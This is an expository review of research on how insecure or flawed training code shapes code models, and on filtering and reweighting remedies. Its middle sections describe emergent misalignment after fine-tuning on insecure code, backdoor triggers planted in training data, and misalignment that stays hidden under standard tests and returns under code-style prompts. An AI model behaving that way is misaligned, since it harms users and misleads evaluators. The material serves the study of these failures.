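The model and its training data were the same in every condition, so Codex had evidently learned enough to write many fixes that it didn't write by default. This weakens the idea that bad demonstrations leave a model unable to do better, but it doesn't rule out inheritance. When a request leaves several possibilities open, the model falls back on some habit, and pretraining is an obvious source of that habit. A vague request and an insecure habit can both contribute to the same vulnerability.

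Later training may also cause models to write insecure code. If developers reward a model only when its code passes ordinary tests, the training doesn't discourage inherited flaws such as pasting names into queries. It can also favour insecure code that wasn't common in the demonstrations. For example, a model rewarded only for connecting to a test server could learn to write the empty trust manager. To separate this effect from inheritance, researchers could compare a model before and after this training.

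Models may also write poor code because their training data contains too few good examples. This isn't an inherited flaw, because the defect doesn't have to appear in any demonstration. He and colleagues cite a test of Rust programming in which models solved 56.1% of tasks that relied on features they could have learned in training, but only 32.5% of tasks that relied on newer ones. To close that gap, developers would have to add examples of the newer features or give the model the documentation when it's relevant, since deleting bad code wouldn't help.

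It can be hard to tell which part of the training data a flaw came from. Codex sometimes wrote comments with social biases like those of GPT-3, but when researchers inspected comments in the GitHub code used to train Codex, they didn't find the same biases. The most likely source was the general text that GPT-3 had learned from.

### How much of the evidence is causal

He and colleagues examined whether the 114 papers in their review linked particular problems in training data to particular problems in generated code. Ten papers linked vulnerable training examples to security weaknesses in the output. These papers used quite different methods, and some of them studied only one side of the connection:

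| Kind of evidence | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| An audit of a training collection | Vulnerable code was available to learn from |
| A comparison of a model's output with old vulnerabilities and their fixes | The model writes some of the same flaws as people |
| Training with deliberately planted malicious code | Such examples can cause the model to write that code |

The audit of The Stack and the Copilot study are both among the ten. Neither changed the training data, so neither can show that removing vulnerable files would have changed a model's output. Together they can't show this either, because Copilot's developers hadn't revealed whether its training data included the files in the Copilot study.

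He and colleagues describe a training experiment with hardware description code, which engineers use to design chips. Researchers added training examples that paired a trigger with malicious code, and the trained model produced the malicious code when a request contained the trigger. Because the researchers planted the examples, the experiment shows that training data can cause insecure output, but not how much of the insecure code that models write by accident comes from flawed training data. An attacker can choose a consistent, distinctive pattern, whereas accidental flaws are scattered among secure examples and may have no obvious trigger.

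He and colleagues therefore describe results as associations unless a study isolates a cause. They also warn against treating the number of papers as a measure of an effect's strength. Researchers may be more likely to publish an intervention that works than one that changes nothing, and the reviewers could not combine the results into a single estimate because the studies used different models, tasks and measures.

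The causal evidence is better for ordinary defects, partly because a computer can check for some of them automatically. In one experiment, researchers kept the model's design, the amount of training text and the other data the same, but removed code that failed to compile (code the computer couldn't translate into a runnable program). The model trained without this code wrote correct code more often than the one trained with it. This is more direct evidence of inheritance than finding the same bug in human code and a model's output, because the flawed code was the intended difference between the two models.

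The effect can be small, however. In another comparison, removing syntax errors from the training data lowered the share of invalid programs from 7.13% to 6.68%, a reduction of about one-sixteenth. The remaining invalid programs must have come from flaws that the cleaning missed or from causes other than flawed examples.

A file with a syntax error usually won't run, so its author has a strong reason to fix the error before sharing the file, and a model sees the correct form almost everywhere else. A query with user input pasted into it can run without any such warning, so the insecure form can be common. Cleaning the training data could therefore matter more for insecure code than for syntax errors, but this is only a prediction. Testing it requires training otherwise identical models with and without the insecure demonstrations, as a controlled filtering experiment has since done.

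## When training on insecure code changes behaviour outside code

The flaws described so far appear only in the kind of task where the model learned them. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming after they trained it to write insecure code. It praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and stated falsehoods. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in many unrelated areas. Experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict it, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*.

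### The experiment and the teaching control

Betley's training set paired 6,000 requests for Python code with answers that contained vulnerabilities. The users didn't ask for insecure code, and the answers didn't mention the vulnerabilities. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on these pairs, then asked it eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Another language model scored the replies, and a reply counted as misaligned if it was coherent but clearly harmful.

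GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley's group picked those questions afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. The rate also depended heavily on wording, rising from 20% to 65% when the researchers changed the eight questions to resemble coding tasks (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*).

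Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. A model trained on secure answers to the same requests did not become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code wasn't enough by itself. Another model was trained on the same insecure answers, but the users in its training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. That model also looked normal on the standard questions, so the vulnerabilities alone can't explain the effect. Evidently it mattered that the original training data showed an assistant slipping insecure code to users who wanted working software, rather than helping users who had asked for it.

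Insecure code has a much weaker effect on most other models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 openly available models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes results from Dickson (2025), who found that nine open models gave misaligned answers 0.68% of the time after training on insecure code, against 0.07% without it. Training on bad advice about health or money usually has a stronger effect. Format may be part of the reason. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote the same content as advice and as code, and the code versions produced roughly half as much misalignment.

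### What kind of author writes such code?

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning changes which kind of author the model imitates. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text by many kinds of author, including malicious ones. Hidden vulnerabilities are more typical of a malicious author than of a helpful one, so training can reduce the loss by making the model's output more like a malicious author's. Malicious authors also write unpleasant things about other subjects, which would explain why the model's behaviour changes outside code. The same reasoning explained why models match the quality of surrounding code, but fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so the effect persists when the code is no longer in the context.

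Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such a change inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters and became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and decreasing it made the misaligned models behave better. This is evidence that the feature influences the behaviour, though several other features, many related to sarcasm, had similar effects.

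Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding it for insecure code. It became misaligned even though it received scores instead of examples to copy. Its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona". A score carries very little information about how a malicious person talks, so the model probably learned how to behave this way during pretraining.

Li and colleagues argue against the idea that the model adopts a general evil persona. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each test question was to the training data. The closer the question, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models simply instructed to be evil didn't show this pattern consistently. The researchers found that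 the internal direction associated with misalignment after training on insecure code had almost nothing in common with the one produced by bad medical advice. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on the medical advice raised its misalignment from about 4% to 15%.

These results fit a persona that appears in some contexts and not others better than a single evil character that takes over everywhere. The correlation overstates how well the distance measure works, because Li and colleagues report the best-performing layer of each model, although many other layers gave similar results.

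Other explanations don't involve an author. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that narrow fine-tuning wears away the model's earlier safety training. In support of this, Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned deteriorated more. But Wang and colleagues saw similar misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the loss of that training cannot be the whole explanation.

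The training method may also affect how misaligned a model becomes. Researchers often fine-tune with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model fixed. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, misalignment was highest when this set was of medium size, which fits the idea that a restricted model learns a crude general rule. LoRA isn't necessary for misalignment, though. *Model organisms for emergent misalignment* reports rates of up to 36% in a 14-billion-parameter model after researchers trained all its parameters on other harmful datasets.

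### Remedies that pass the usual tests

Developers can try to treat this problem by diluting the bad examples with good ones, training the model on good examples afterwards, or changing the training prompts so that the bad behaviour looks permitted. Dubiński and colleagues tested all three and found that each improved the results on standard questions, but misaligned answers returned when the questions resembled the training data. They call this conditional misalignment.

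To test dilution, the researchers mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The code-style test used the same eight questions, plus an instruction to fill in a template and write the answer as a Python string. To test the effect of later benign training, they fine-tuned first on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. They tested the teaching data by adding a note to each question that the user was preparing class materials.

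| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, questions like the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% benign chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% benign chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 benign chats | GPT-4o | about 0.1% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |

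Under the code-style prompt, diluting the insecure code reduced misalignment surprisingly little. GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose only from 22.3% to 25.0% as the share of insecure code increased from 20% to 90%, and even 5% insecure code left some misalignment. But on standard questions, a model trained on 90% insecure code still appeared aligned. Some individual questions also gave odd results that don't show in the average. When asked what they would wish for, models gave fewer misaligned answers as the share of insecure code rose past a certain point, and the researchers found the same pattern when they trained extra models to check.

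Separating the good and bad examples by subject gave a similar result. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes that were safe except for the fish dishes, 20% of the total, which contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When a bored user mentioned a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned, although the training included nothing harmful about boredom.

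Later benign training worked far better than dilution, but about ten of 2,400 answers (0.41%) were still misaligned, concentrated in two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The teaching result is also uneven, because GPT-4o trained on the same teaching data gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the classroom note. Betley's original control therefore largely holds for the model Betley used.

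A remedy called inoculation prompting extends this reframing. Developers add an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour expected, and leave it out when people use the model. They hope training will tie the behaviour to the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Afterwards, harmless instructions to be truthful or direct could bring out misaligned answers. The same instructions did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

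The triggers can be hard to guess. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the trained models almost never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction but nearly always did with it. They sometimes also did so when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

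Inoculation works better when the training examples are closer to what the model would write itself. In a test with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the training instruction 21.6% of the time if it had learned from another model's answers, and 11.6% if it had learned from its own. Including written reasoning in the examples also helped. Anthropic, whose reinforcement learning trains models on their own answers and includes written reasoning, reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%.

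Training on mixed data makes such triggers likely. If insecure answers appear only after coding requests, a model minimises its loss by being malicious after coding requests and helpful elsewhere. Good examples in a different format therefore teach the model when to behave well without correcting its behaviour in the original context. A tester who doesn't know about the bad data may never ask a question that contains the trigger. For a coding assistant, though, the trigger in these experiments is part of ordinary work.

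Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early. In the runs where misalignment appeared, the model had typically learned 93% of the task beforehand. But the task was writing insecure code, so stopping there would leave the inherited flaw almost intact. One of the early-stopped models also behaved much like the fully trained one when given hostile prompts.

### Do ordinary mistakes have the same effect?

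Public code differs from Betley's training set in the demonstrators' intent, the concentration of flaws and the stage at which the model sees them.

The examples in Betley's dataset were deliberately insecure. A programmer who pastes a visitor's name into a query usually means no harm, and the teaching control suggests that apparent purpose matters. But a model is trained only on the text, where an honest mistake can look the same as sabotage. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowingly Wrong* that answers don't have to be harmful to cause misalignment. They trained models on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The more clearly the original model rated an answer as false, the more misaligned the model became after training, from 4% for slightly wrong mathematics to over 60% for nonsense.

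If the same is true of code, training on an accidental vulnerability could change a model's behaviour outside code when the model can already recognise the vulnerability as wrong. Many accidental vulnerabilities are subtle, which would put them towards the mild end of that range. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues didn't test code, so this is a guess.

Concentration probably matters more. Every answer in Betley's set was insecure, whereas flawed public code sits among a great deal of sound code. A simple calculation shows why that would matter if training favours whichever author best predicts the data. Suppose a saboteur makes 95% of functions insecure and a careless programmer makes 30% insecure. After $n$ functions, $k$ of them insecure, the odds of saboteur against careless programmer change by a factor of

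$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.30}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{0.05}{0.70}\right)^{n-k}$$

In an example with made-up rates of insecure code for careless programmers and saboteurs, seeing ten insecure functions out of ten multiplies the odds of sabotage by about 100,000. Seeing only three out of ten divides those odds by more than three million. Real training doesn't carry out this calculation, but scattered flaws are clearly much better evidence of carelessness than of malice.

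When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of secure and insecure code, it showed mild misalignment on standard questions only once 75% of the examples were insecure. The toxic persona feature had already become more active at 5%. At that same share, Dubiński and colleagues could bring out misaligned answers with a code-style prompt. Individual examples also differ in their effect. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), removing 20% of the bad examples lowered misalignment by five percentage points or raised it by ten, depending on which ones the researchers removed.

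Models see most public code in pretraining, before developers train them to act as assistants. GPT-4o presumably saw plenty of insecure code then, yet before Betley's fine-tuning it gave no misaligned answers, even with the code-style prompt. OpenAI's later training could have suppressed an earlier effect. Changing the pretraining data doesn't seem to protect a model from bad fine-tuning afterwards. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models became misaligned after such fine-tuning whichever version of the data they had started with. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found, on a small artificial task, that more undesirable data in pretraining sometimes made later misalignment spread further. Neither experiment measured the effect of accidental flaws in real code.

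In the most direct test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 vulnerable functions that people had written for real software. They chose the functions that GPT-4o judged most insecure and had it write a suitable request for each. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but they also rambled, as did models trained on harmless human writing. Once the researchers excluded models that were too incoherent, less than 1% of answers were misaligned. The toxic persona feature wasn't very active either, so they concluded that the misalignment was probably a different effect.

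That is good evidence that vulnerabilities written by humans are far less potent than deliberate ones, even when a developer collects thousands of them, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. The models became incoherent after five to ten training steps, and they may have had too little training before then for emergent misalignment to appear, since Schreiber and Goldstein found that it comes late. Wang and colleagues also used general questions, and Dubiński's results suggest that a code-style prompt would be a harder test.

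## Removing flawed demonstrations before training

Filtering is the most direct remedy for inherited flaws. A person or a program judges each demonstration, and the developer trains the model only on those that pass. Programs have to do most of the judging because, at the pace of Verdi and colleagues' manual review, people would need about 1.9 million hours to check 4.4 million functions, a modest training set for a code model.

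A typical filter scores each demonstration by how likely it is to be flawed, then drops everything above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more flaws but also discards more sound code. Developers who use a static analyser often skip the score and drop anything that triggers a warning.

### Misses and false alarms

A filter can miss a flawed demonstration, which the model can still copy, or remove a sound one, so the model loses a good example. Recall is the share of flawed demonstrations that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed demonstrations that were flawed.

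The classifier that Fischer and colleagues built to find insecure Android snippets makes a convenient example, although they didn't use it to clean training data. It counts the words and symbols in a snippet, gives more weight to the rarer ones, and takes no account of how the code works. Its best round of testing covered 272 snippets:

| | Kept | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Secure snippets | 181 | 7 |
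| Insecure snippets | 19 | 65 |

$$\text{recall} = \frac{65}{65+19} \approx 77\% \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{65}{65+7} \approx 90\%$$

Before filtering, 84 of the 272 snippets (31%) were insecure. Filtering left 200 snippets, of which 19 (9.5%) were insecure. It also removed seven of the 188 secure snippets, just under 4%. The filter caught 65 of the 84 insecure snippets, or 77%, but its average recall over many rounds was slightly lower, at nearly 75%. All these figures depend on the reviewers' labels being correct, and experts often disagree about such snippets.

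A filter like this could change a model's behaviour a great deal. Suppose 70% of the database lookups in a training set are insecure. A filter with the error rates above would reduce that share to 35%. An ideal imitator that always picks the most likely version would then go from writing every lookup insecurely to writing every lookup securely.

That calculation assumes that the misses are random, and they usually aren't. The filter treats identical snippets the same way, so it removes all 21 copies of a popular insecure lookup or none of them. If an analyser has no rule for a mistake, every example of it stays in the training data. He and colleagues describe a detector with 189 rules that had 96% precision and 79% recall, but only for the insecure patterns that its rules covered. A detector with an average recall of 79% could catch every instance of some flaws and no instance of others.

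### When flaws are rare

All the snippets in the Android test used a security library, which is why so many were insecure. Most public code contains far fewer vulnerabilities. If the classifier kept the same error rates on other collections, the results would look like this:

| Insecure share before | Insecure share after | Precision | Secure snippets lost per insecure one removed |
|---|---|---|---|
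| 31% | 9.5% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 5% | 1.2% | 52% | 0.9 |
| 1% | 0.24% | 17% | 4.8 |
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 2% | 48 |

The filter removes 77% of the insecure snippets and just under 4% of the secure ones in every row. But when only one snippet in a hundred is insecure, about five in six of the snippets it removes are secure.

The 4% loss probably falls on secure code that looks like insecure code, such as a careful encryption routine that uses the same library as the careless ones. If so, it matters more than an even loss, which would hardly affect such a huge collection, because a model most needs those demonstrations to learn the secure version.

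Developers can reduce false alarms by filtering in two stages. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* to remove text about dangerous biology from training data. A quick keyword search picked out documents containing at least two suspicious terms, and a trained classifier then checked only those. In the data for the last phase of training, the keyword search flagged 9.36% of documents, and the classifier cleared nearly half of them. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computation as training the model. A code filter could work similarly, searching first for database or encryption calls and then running a slower analyser on the matches.

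### A small experiment with five prompts

In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) tested whether filtering insecure code out of the training data makes a code model more secure. They ran the static analyser Bandit on 113,811 Python functions from CodeSearchNet, a collection of GitHub functions with descriptions. Bandit flagged 6,965 of them (6%). They then trained two copies of an existing model, CodeT5, one on all the functions and the other on only those that Bandit hadn't flagged. They gave both models five prompts for tasks in which programmers often introduce vulnerabilities.

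They submitted each prompt three times, but each model gave the same output every time, so they had five functions per model to compare. For three of the prompts, neither model wrote anything usable. When asked to run a shell command, the model trained on everything repeated the same pointless check more than 50 times and never ran a command. For the fourth prompt, which asked for a function that loads data from a file, both models chose a safe method.

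The two models differed only on the database prompt. The model trained on all the data pasted the username into the query, while the model trained on filtered data used question marks as placeholders. But its query had no quotation marks around it, repeated the same condition over and over, and was never given the username. Xia and Alalfi classed the function as secure and "correctable". Even with their corrected query, the function returns True whenever the query runs without an error, whether or not the user exists.

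One difference in five prompts could easily be luck, and training the same two models again might reverse it. Xia and Alalfi call their evidence weak in one place but conclude elsewhere that filtering improved security without sacrificing correctness. The experiment can't support either half of that conclusion, because most of the output was too incoherent to judge. Their suggested reasons for the poor output include short training, the removal of comments from the code, and a 1,024-character limit that cut off long functions.

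### A much larger comparison

Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, ran a more informative version of this experiment. They collected 4.4 million Python functions with descriptions from The Stack and checked them against 686 rules with the static analyser Semgrep. To make a cleaned set, they removed the 5.8% that triggered a warning or contained a syntax error. They then fine-tuned one copy of DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion parameters) on the full set and another on the cleaned set, and had both write the same 551,641 functions.

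Semgrep found at least one problem in 5.85% of the functions from the model trained on unfiltered data and 2.16% of those from the model trained on filtered data. The two models had about the same functional correctness, solving 51% and 50%, respectively, of the problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with tests.

Most of these problems had nothing to do with security. Semgrep also warns about poor habits, such as making a web request without a time limit, and about code that is hard to maintain. Improta and colleagues report the total number of problems and the share of each type, from which we can work out approximate counts:

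| Type of problem | Trained on everything | Trained on cleaned code | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | 47,900 | 13,800 | 71% |
| Best practice | 18,400 | 4,600 | 75% |
| Security | 5,030 | 2,760 | 45% |
| Correctness | 1,880 | 1,280 | 32% |
| All types | 73,251 | 22,466 | 69% |

Security problems therefore fell by less than the overall result suggests. They still fell much more than syntax errors, which dropped by only about a sixteenth in the same experiment. This fits the earlier prediction that cleaning matters more for insecure code.

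The fine-tuning data was the only intended difference between the two models, so this is good evidence that the unfiltered model inherited many of its security problems from the functions that the researchers removed. Semgrep had flagged nothing in the cleaned data, yet the filtered model still produced about 2,760 security problems, which suggests a limit to filtering at this stage. Some probably came from DeepSeek-Coder's pretraining on two trillion tokens, mostly code, which the researchers couldn't inspect. Before any fine-tuning, the model produced about 5,150 security problems on the same task. Fine-tuning on the full set barely changed that number, while fine-tuning on the cleaned data roughly halved it. The comparison with the original model is rough because more than 15% of its functions had syntax errors.

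The true reduction in vulnerabilities may be smaller than 45%, because Semgrep both filtered the training data and scored the output. Any kind of vulnerability it misses stays in the training data and isn't counted in the output. If Semgrep could detect only half of the vulnerabilities in the output, and filtering had no effect on the rest, the true reduction would be about 23%. Improta and colleagues checked 400 warnings by hand and judged almost 98% of them correct, but that check couldn't reveal vulnerabilities Semgrep had missed.

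Some of the warnings may also concern harmless uses of MD5. In one example, the task was to write a function that hashes a vehicle's listing number, perhaps only to label a row in a table. The unfiltered model used MD5, which triggered a warning, and the filtered model used a stronger hash function. The change could still be worthwhile, since the stronger function does the same job and is safer to copy.

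### Replacing a flawed file with its corrected version

Deleting a flawed file also removes whatever is useful in it. Replacing the Java snippet for printing XML with its corrected version, for example, would keep the demonstration of how to print XML and make it secure.

Let $s$ be the insecure share of the demonstrations of some task and $r$ the filter's recall, and ignore false alarms. The insecure share afterwards is

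$$\frac{s(1-r)}{1-sr} \text{ with deletion,} \qquad s(1-r) \text{ with replacement.}$$

Suppose there are ten demonstrations of printing XML, seven of them insecure, and the filter finds five of the seven. Deleting those five leaves five demonstrations, two of them insecure (40%), while replacing them with secure versions leaves ten, two of them insecure (20%). Replacement has the greatest advantage when nearly every demonstration of a task is flawed, because deletion could then leave the model with almost nothing to learn from.

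Corrected versions of insecure code are hard to get. A developer could automatically swap in the fixed versions that Jahanshahi and Mockus traced in their audit of The Stack, but those cover only a tiny share of the files, and most insecure code has no recorded fix. An analyser may flag an insecure query but be unable to fix it. Hand-checked pairs of flawed and fixed code exist, but there are far too few for a pretraining dataset.

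Language models can write corrections on a larger scale. He and colleagues describe SwallowCode, a Python collection. Its makers first removed files with syntax errors or poor scores from a code checker, then had a language model rewrite the rest. Rewriting took 22% more computation than having a model score the code and keeping only the best, but it led to larger gains on HumanEval and similar tests.

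Automatic renaming, one part of the rewriting, lowered scores by about ten points on MBPP, another set of Python problems. The tests may have expected particular function names, so a model that had learned to choose tidier names could have failed even when its code worked. In DataRecipe, another project that He and colleagues review, neither tidying the code nor correcting mismatches between code and descriptions produced a significant overall improvement.

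Those projects measured whether the code worked, so they don't show whether rewriting reduces vulnerabilities. A model that rewrites millions of files could also introduce its own insecure coding patterns into all of them, replacing scattered, independent errors with a shared one.

### The cost in coverage

Critics of filtering argue that it makes a model less capable, because flawed code is often the only code available for unusual tasks. A filter that removes 6% of a collection might remove no sorting algorithms but most of the examples that run shell commands or connect to an old payment system. The model would then write fewer vulnerabilities partly because it had become worse at those tasks.

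HumanEval is unlikely to detect such a loss. Its problems are short, self-contained functions, and there are only 164 of them, too few to rule out a difference of a few percentage points. Improta and colleagues' larger test is somewhat reassuring. Both models reproduced about 11% of the 551,641 functions exactly as programmers had written them, and their output was equally similar to the originals overall. Those functions came from the same source as the training data, so a widespread loss of ability should have been visible. A loss confined to a few rare tasks could still be too small to notice in the average.

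Other filtering experiments do show losses of this kind. In one, by He and colleagues, removing long files helped a model on short problems when computing power was limited, but made it worse at handling long files. The benefit on short problems disappeared with more training. Another filter, CleanTest, removed irrelevant or faulty examples of Java unit tests, which are small programs that check other code. It shortened fine-tuning by 25% on one dataset and 10% on another and improved most results, but in one case the share of StarCoder's tests that compiled fell by 10.61%.

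These filters didn't target vulnerabilities, so a security filter may affect performance differently. Their results still show that developers need to test a model on the tasks that lose the most code to filtering. For a security filter, that means checking the model's average score and whether it can still write working database lookups and encryption.

### Does a model need to see bad examples?

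A second argument against filtering is that programmers ask models to review code as well as write it, and a model that has never seen an injection flaw may not notice one. Training on some bad code might even help a model avoid writing it.

The best evidence for this argument comes from a study of toxic text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text and varying amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of each version's training data. Versions trained on more 4chan text were better at identifying toxic statements. They also wrote more toxic text, at least until 4chan posts reached 20% of the data.

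Later treatment reversed that disadvantage. One method, steering, finds a direction in the model's internal activity associated with toxic text and pushes the activity away from it while the model writes. The scores below measure the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100 on a standard set of prompts:

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
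| An instruction to avoid toxic text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| A form of preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

With weak steering, the two models remained almost equally good at predicting ordinary text. Li and colleagues think that a model trained on too few toxic examples represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated ideas, so steering against it disturbs other abilities. In a tiny artificial model, they found that rarer patterns did overlap more with others. But beyond about 10% toxic text, the steered models became more toxic again.

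This experiment added bad text to a fixed amount of good text, so it didn't measure the effect of a filter removing good text. Li and colleagues cite earlier work that removed toxic text from pretraining data. Models trained on the filtered data were worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions on most subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues had the opposite goal of building a model with no knowledge of dangerous biology. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and their strongest filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. On questions without multiple-choice answers to compare, the filtered model did no better than chance, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The missing knowledge was also hard to restore, even with further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed.

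The two studies are compatible, since both found that a model learns less about a subject when its training data contains less of it. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data to produce this effect. It was a drawback for Li and colleagues because their model needed to recognise toxic text to avoid it.

Insecure code is closer to toxic text in this respect, since a model should be able to recognise SQL injection without writing it by accident. But toxicity may be simpler for a model to learn, because security weaknesses vary widely. An empty trust manager, for example, has little in common with a C function that writes past the end of its memory. A model might not form a single idea of "insecure" that developers could steer it away from. Li and colleagues leave other kinds of bad data to future research.

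The biology result applies less well to insecure code. Documents about dangerous viruses share a subject and a vocabulary, so a filter can remove them all without touching cookery or history. But secure and insecure lookups share a subject and nearly all their words. A keyword filter strict enough to remove every insecure lookup would also remove most of the secure ones, and with them the ability to write the secure lookups programmers want. The lack of damage to unrelated abilities is weak evidence here, because the ability at risk is closely related to the flaw.

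O'Brien and colleagues found one limit of filtering that probably does apply to code. Filtered models could still use information in the prompt, and they did well when it included a passage containing the answer. A code model trained only on secure lookups might therefore still imitate an insecure one in the project it is editing.

Code filters can also keep explanations of vulnerabilities in the training data. OWASP's advice on SQL injection, for example, contains insecure queries and explains what is wrong with them. A model could learn to recognise the flaw from such text even if a filter removed every insecure query from ordinary programs. Improta and colleagues didn't test whether filtering made their model worse at spotting vulnerabilities, so the size of any such loss for code models is unknown.

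Current filters miss too much bad code to keep it out of a model's training data. A filter with 77% recall would leave about 23,000 insecure lookups in a collection that started with 100,000.

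## Reweighting and labelling flawed demonstrations

A filter either keeps a demonstration or deletes it. Reweighting is milder: the developer keeps every demonstration but makes the doubtful ones count for less. The loss becomes

$$L(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on each recorded choice. A weight of 0 has the same effect as deletion, and removing duplicates is already a form of reweighting.

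Suppose a share $s$ of the demonstrations of some task are insecure, and the developer gives them a weight of $w$ and the secure ones a weight of 1. The ideal imitator then writes the insecure version with probability

$$\frac{sw}{sw + (1-s)}$$

If 70% of the database lookups in the training data are insecure, giving them a weight of 0.25 lowers the insecure share of the output to 37%, and a weight of 0.1 lowers it to 19%. A model that always picks the likeliest version keeps writing the insecure one until the weight falls below 3/7, or about 0.43, and then uses the placeholder every time.

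These figures assume that the developer knows which lookups are insecure. With a detector as accurate as the Android snippet classifier, deleting everything it flags would leave 35% of the lookups insecure. Giving the flagged ones a weight of 0.1 instead would leave 42%, but would let secure snippets flagged by mistake still contribute a little.

Weights help only when the data contains a better way to do the same task. If every demonstration of printing XML in Java lacks the security setting, then $s = 1$ and the formula gives 1 for any weight above zero. The ideal model still learns to print XML, but does it insecurely. A filter with perfect recall would have removed all of these demonstrations, leaving the model no example to learn from.

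### Where the weights come from

People can supply the weights. In 2019 Yueh-Hua Wu and colleagues proposed learning from imperfect demonstrations using confidence scores, which estimate how good each demonstration is likely to be. Fan and colleagues object that manual annotation is slow and expensive. For code, the labels would also be noisy, given how little Verdi's reviewers agreed before discussing their verdicts.

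An approach that takes less work starts with a few demonstrations from a known expert. The developer trains a classifier to tell these from a large unsorted pile, then weights each demonstration by the classifier's output. But training teaches the classifier to score everything in the pile as 0, including any expert work. It also gives low weights to good but non-expert demonstrations, which a beginner could still learn from.

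Fan and colleagues base their weights on an estimate of the advantage, a measure from reinforcement learning:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

$V$ is the total reward the learner can expect if it carries on as usual from situation $s$. $Q$ is what it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and then carries on as usual. The advantage, $Q - V$, is positive when the demonstrated action is better than what the learner would typically do. ILMAR estimates the probability that the advantage is positive and uses it as the action's weight in training if it is above one half. Otherwise the weight is zero. A mediocre demonstration therefore helps a weak learner but is ignored once the learner performs better than the demonstration.

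ILMAR receives no rewards, so it learns the ranking from assumed comparisons, in which the expert's actions are better than the learner's and both are better than random ones. After each update, it also measures how well the learner predicts the expert's choices and adjusts the weights to improve those predictions.

Fan and colleagues tested ILMAR on four simulated robots that learn to move around. It had one recording that it knew to be expert and a pile of at least 500 others of unknown quality. A score of 0 means no better than random, and 100 means as good as the expert:

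| Expert to poor demonstrations in the pile | Plain cloning | Weights from an expert classifier (ISW-BC) | Weights from estimated advantage (ILMAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 98.4 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 1 to 1 | 89.3 | 96.4 | 97.5 |
| 1 to 4 | 71.0 | 77.3 | 93.2 |

Weighting the demonstrations made a large difference when most of them were poor, but almost none when most were good. The check against the expert's choices was useful only as a supplement. When it alone set the weights, training became unstable and the score in the hardest test was 58.6, lower than with plain cloning.

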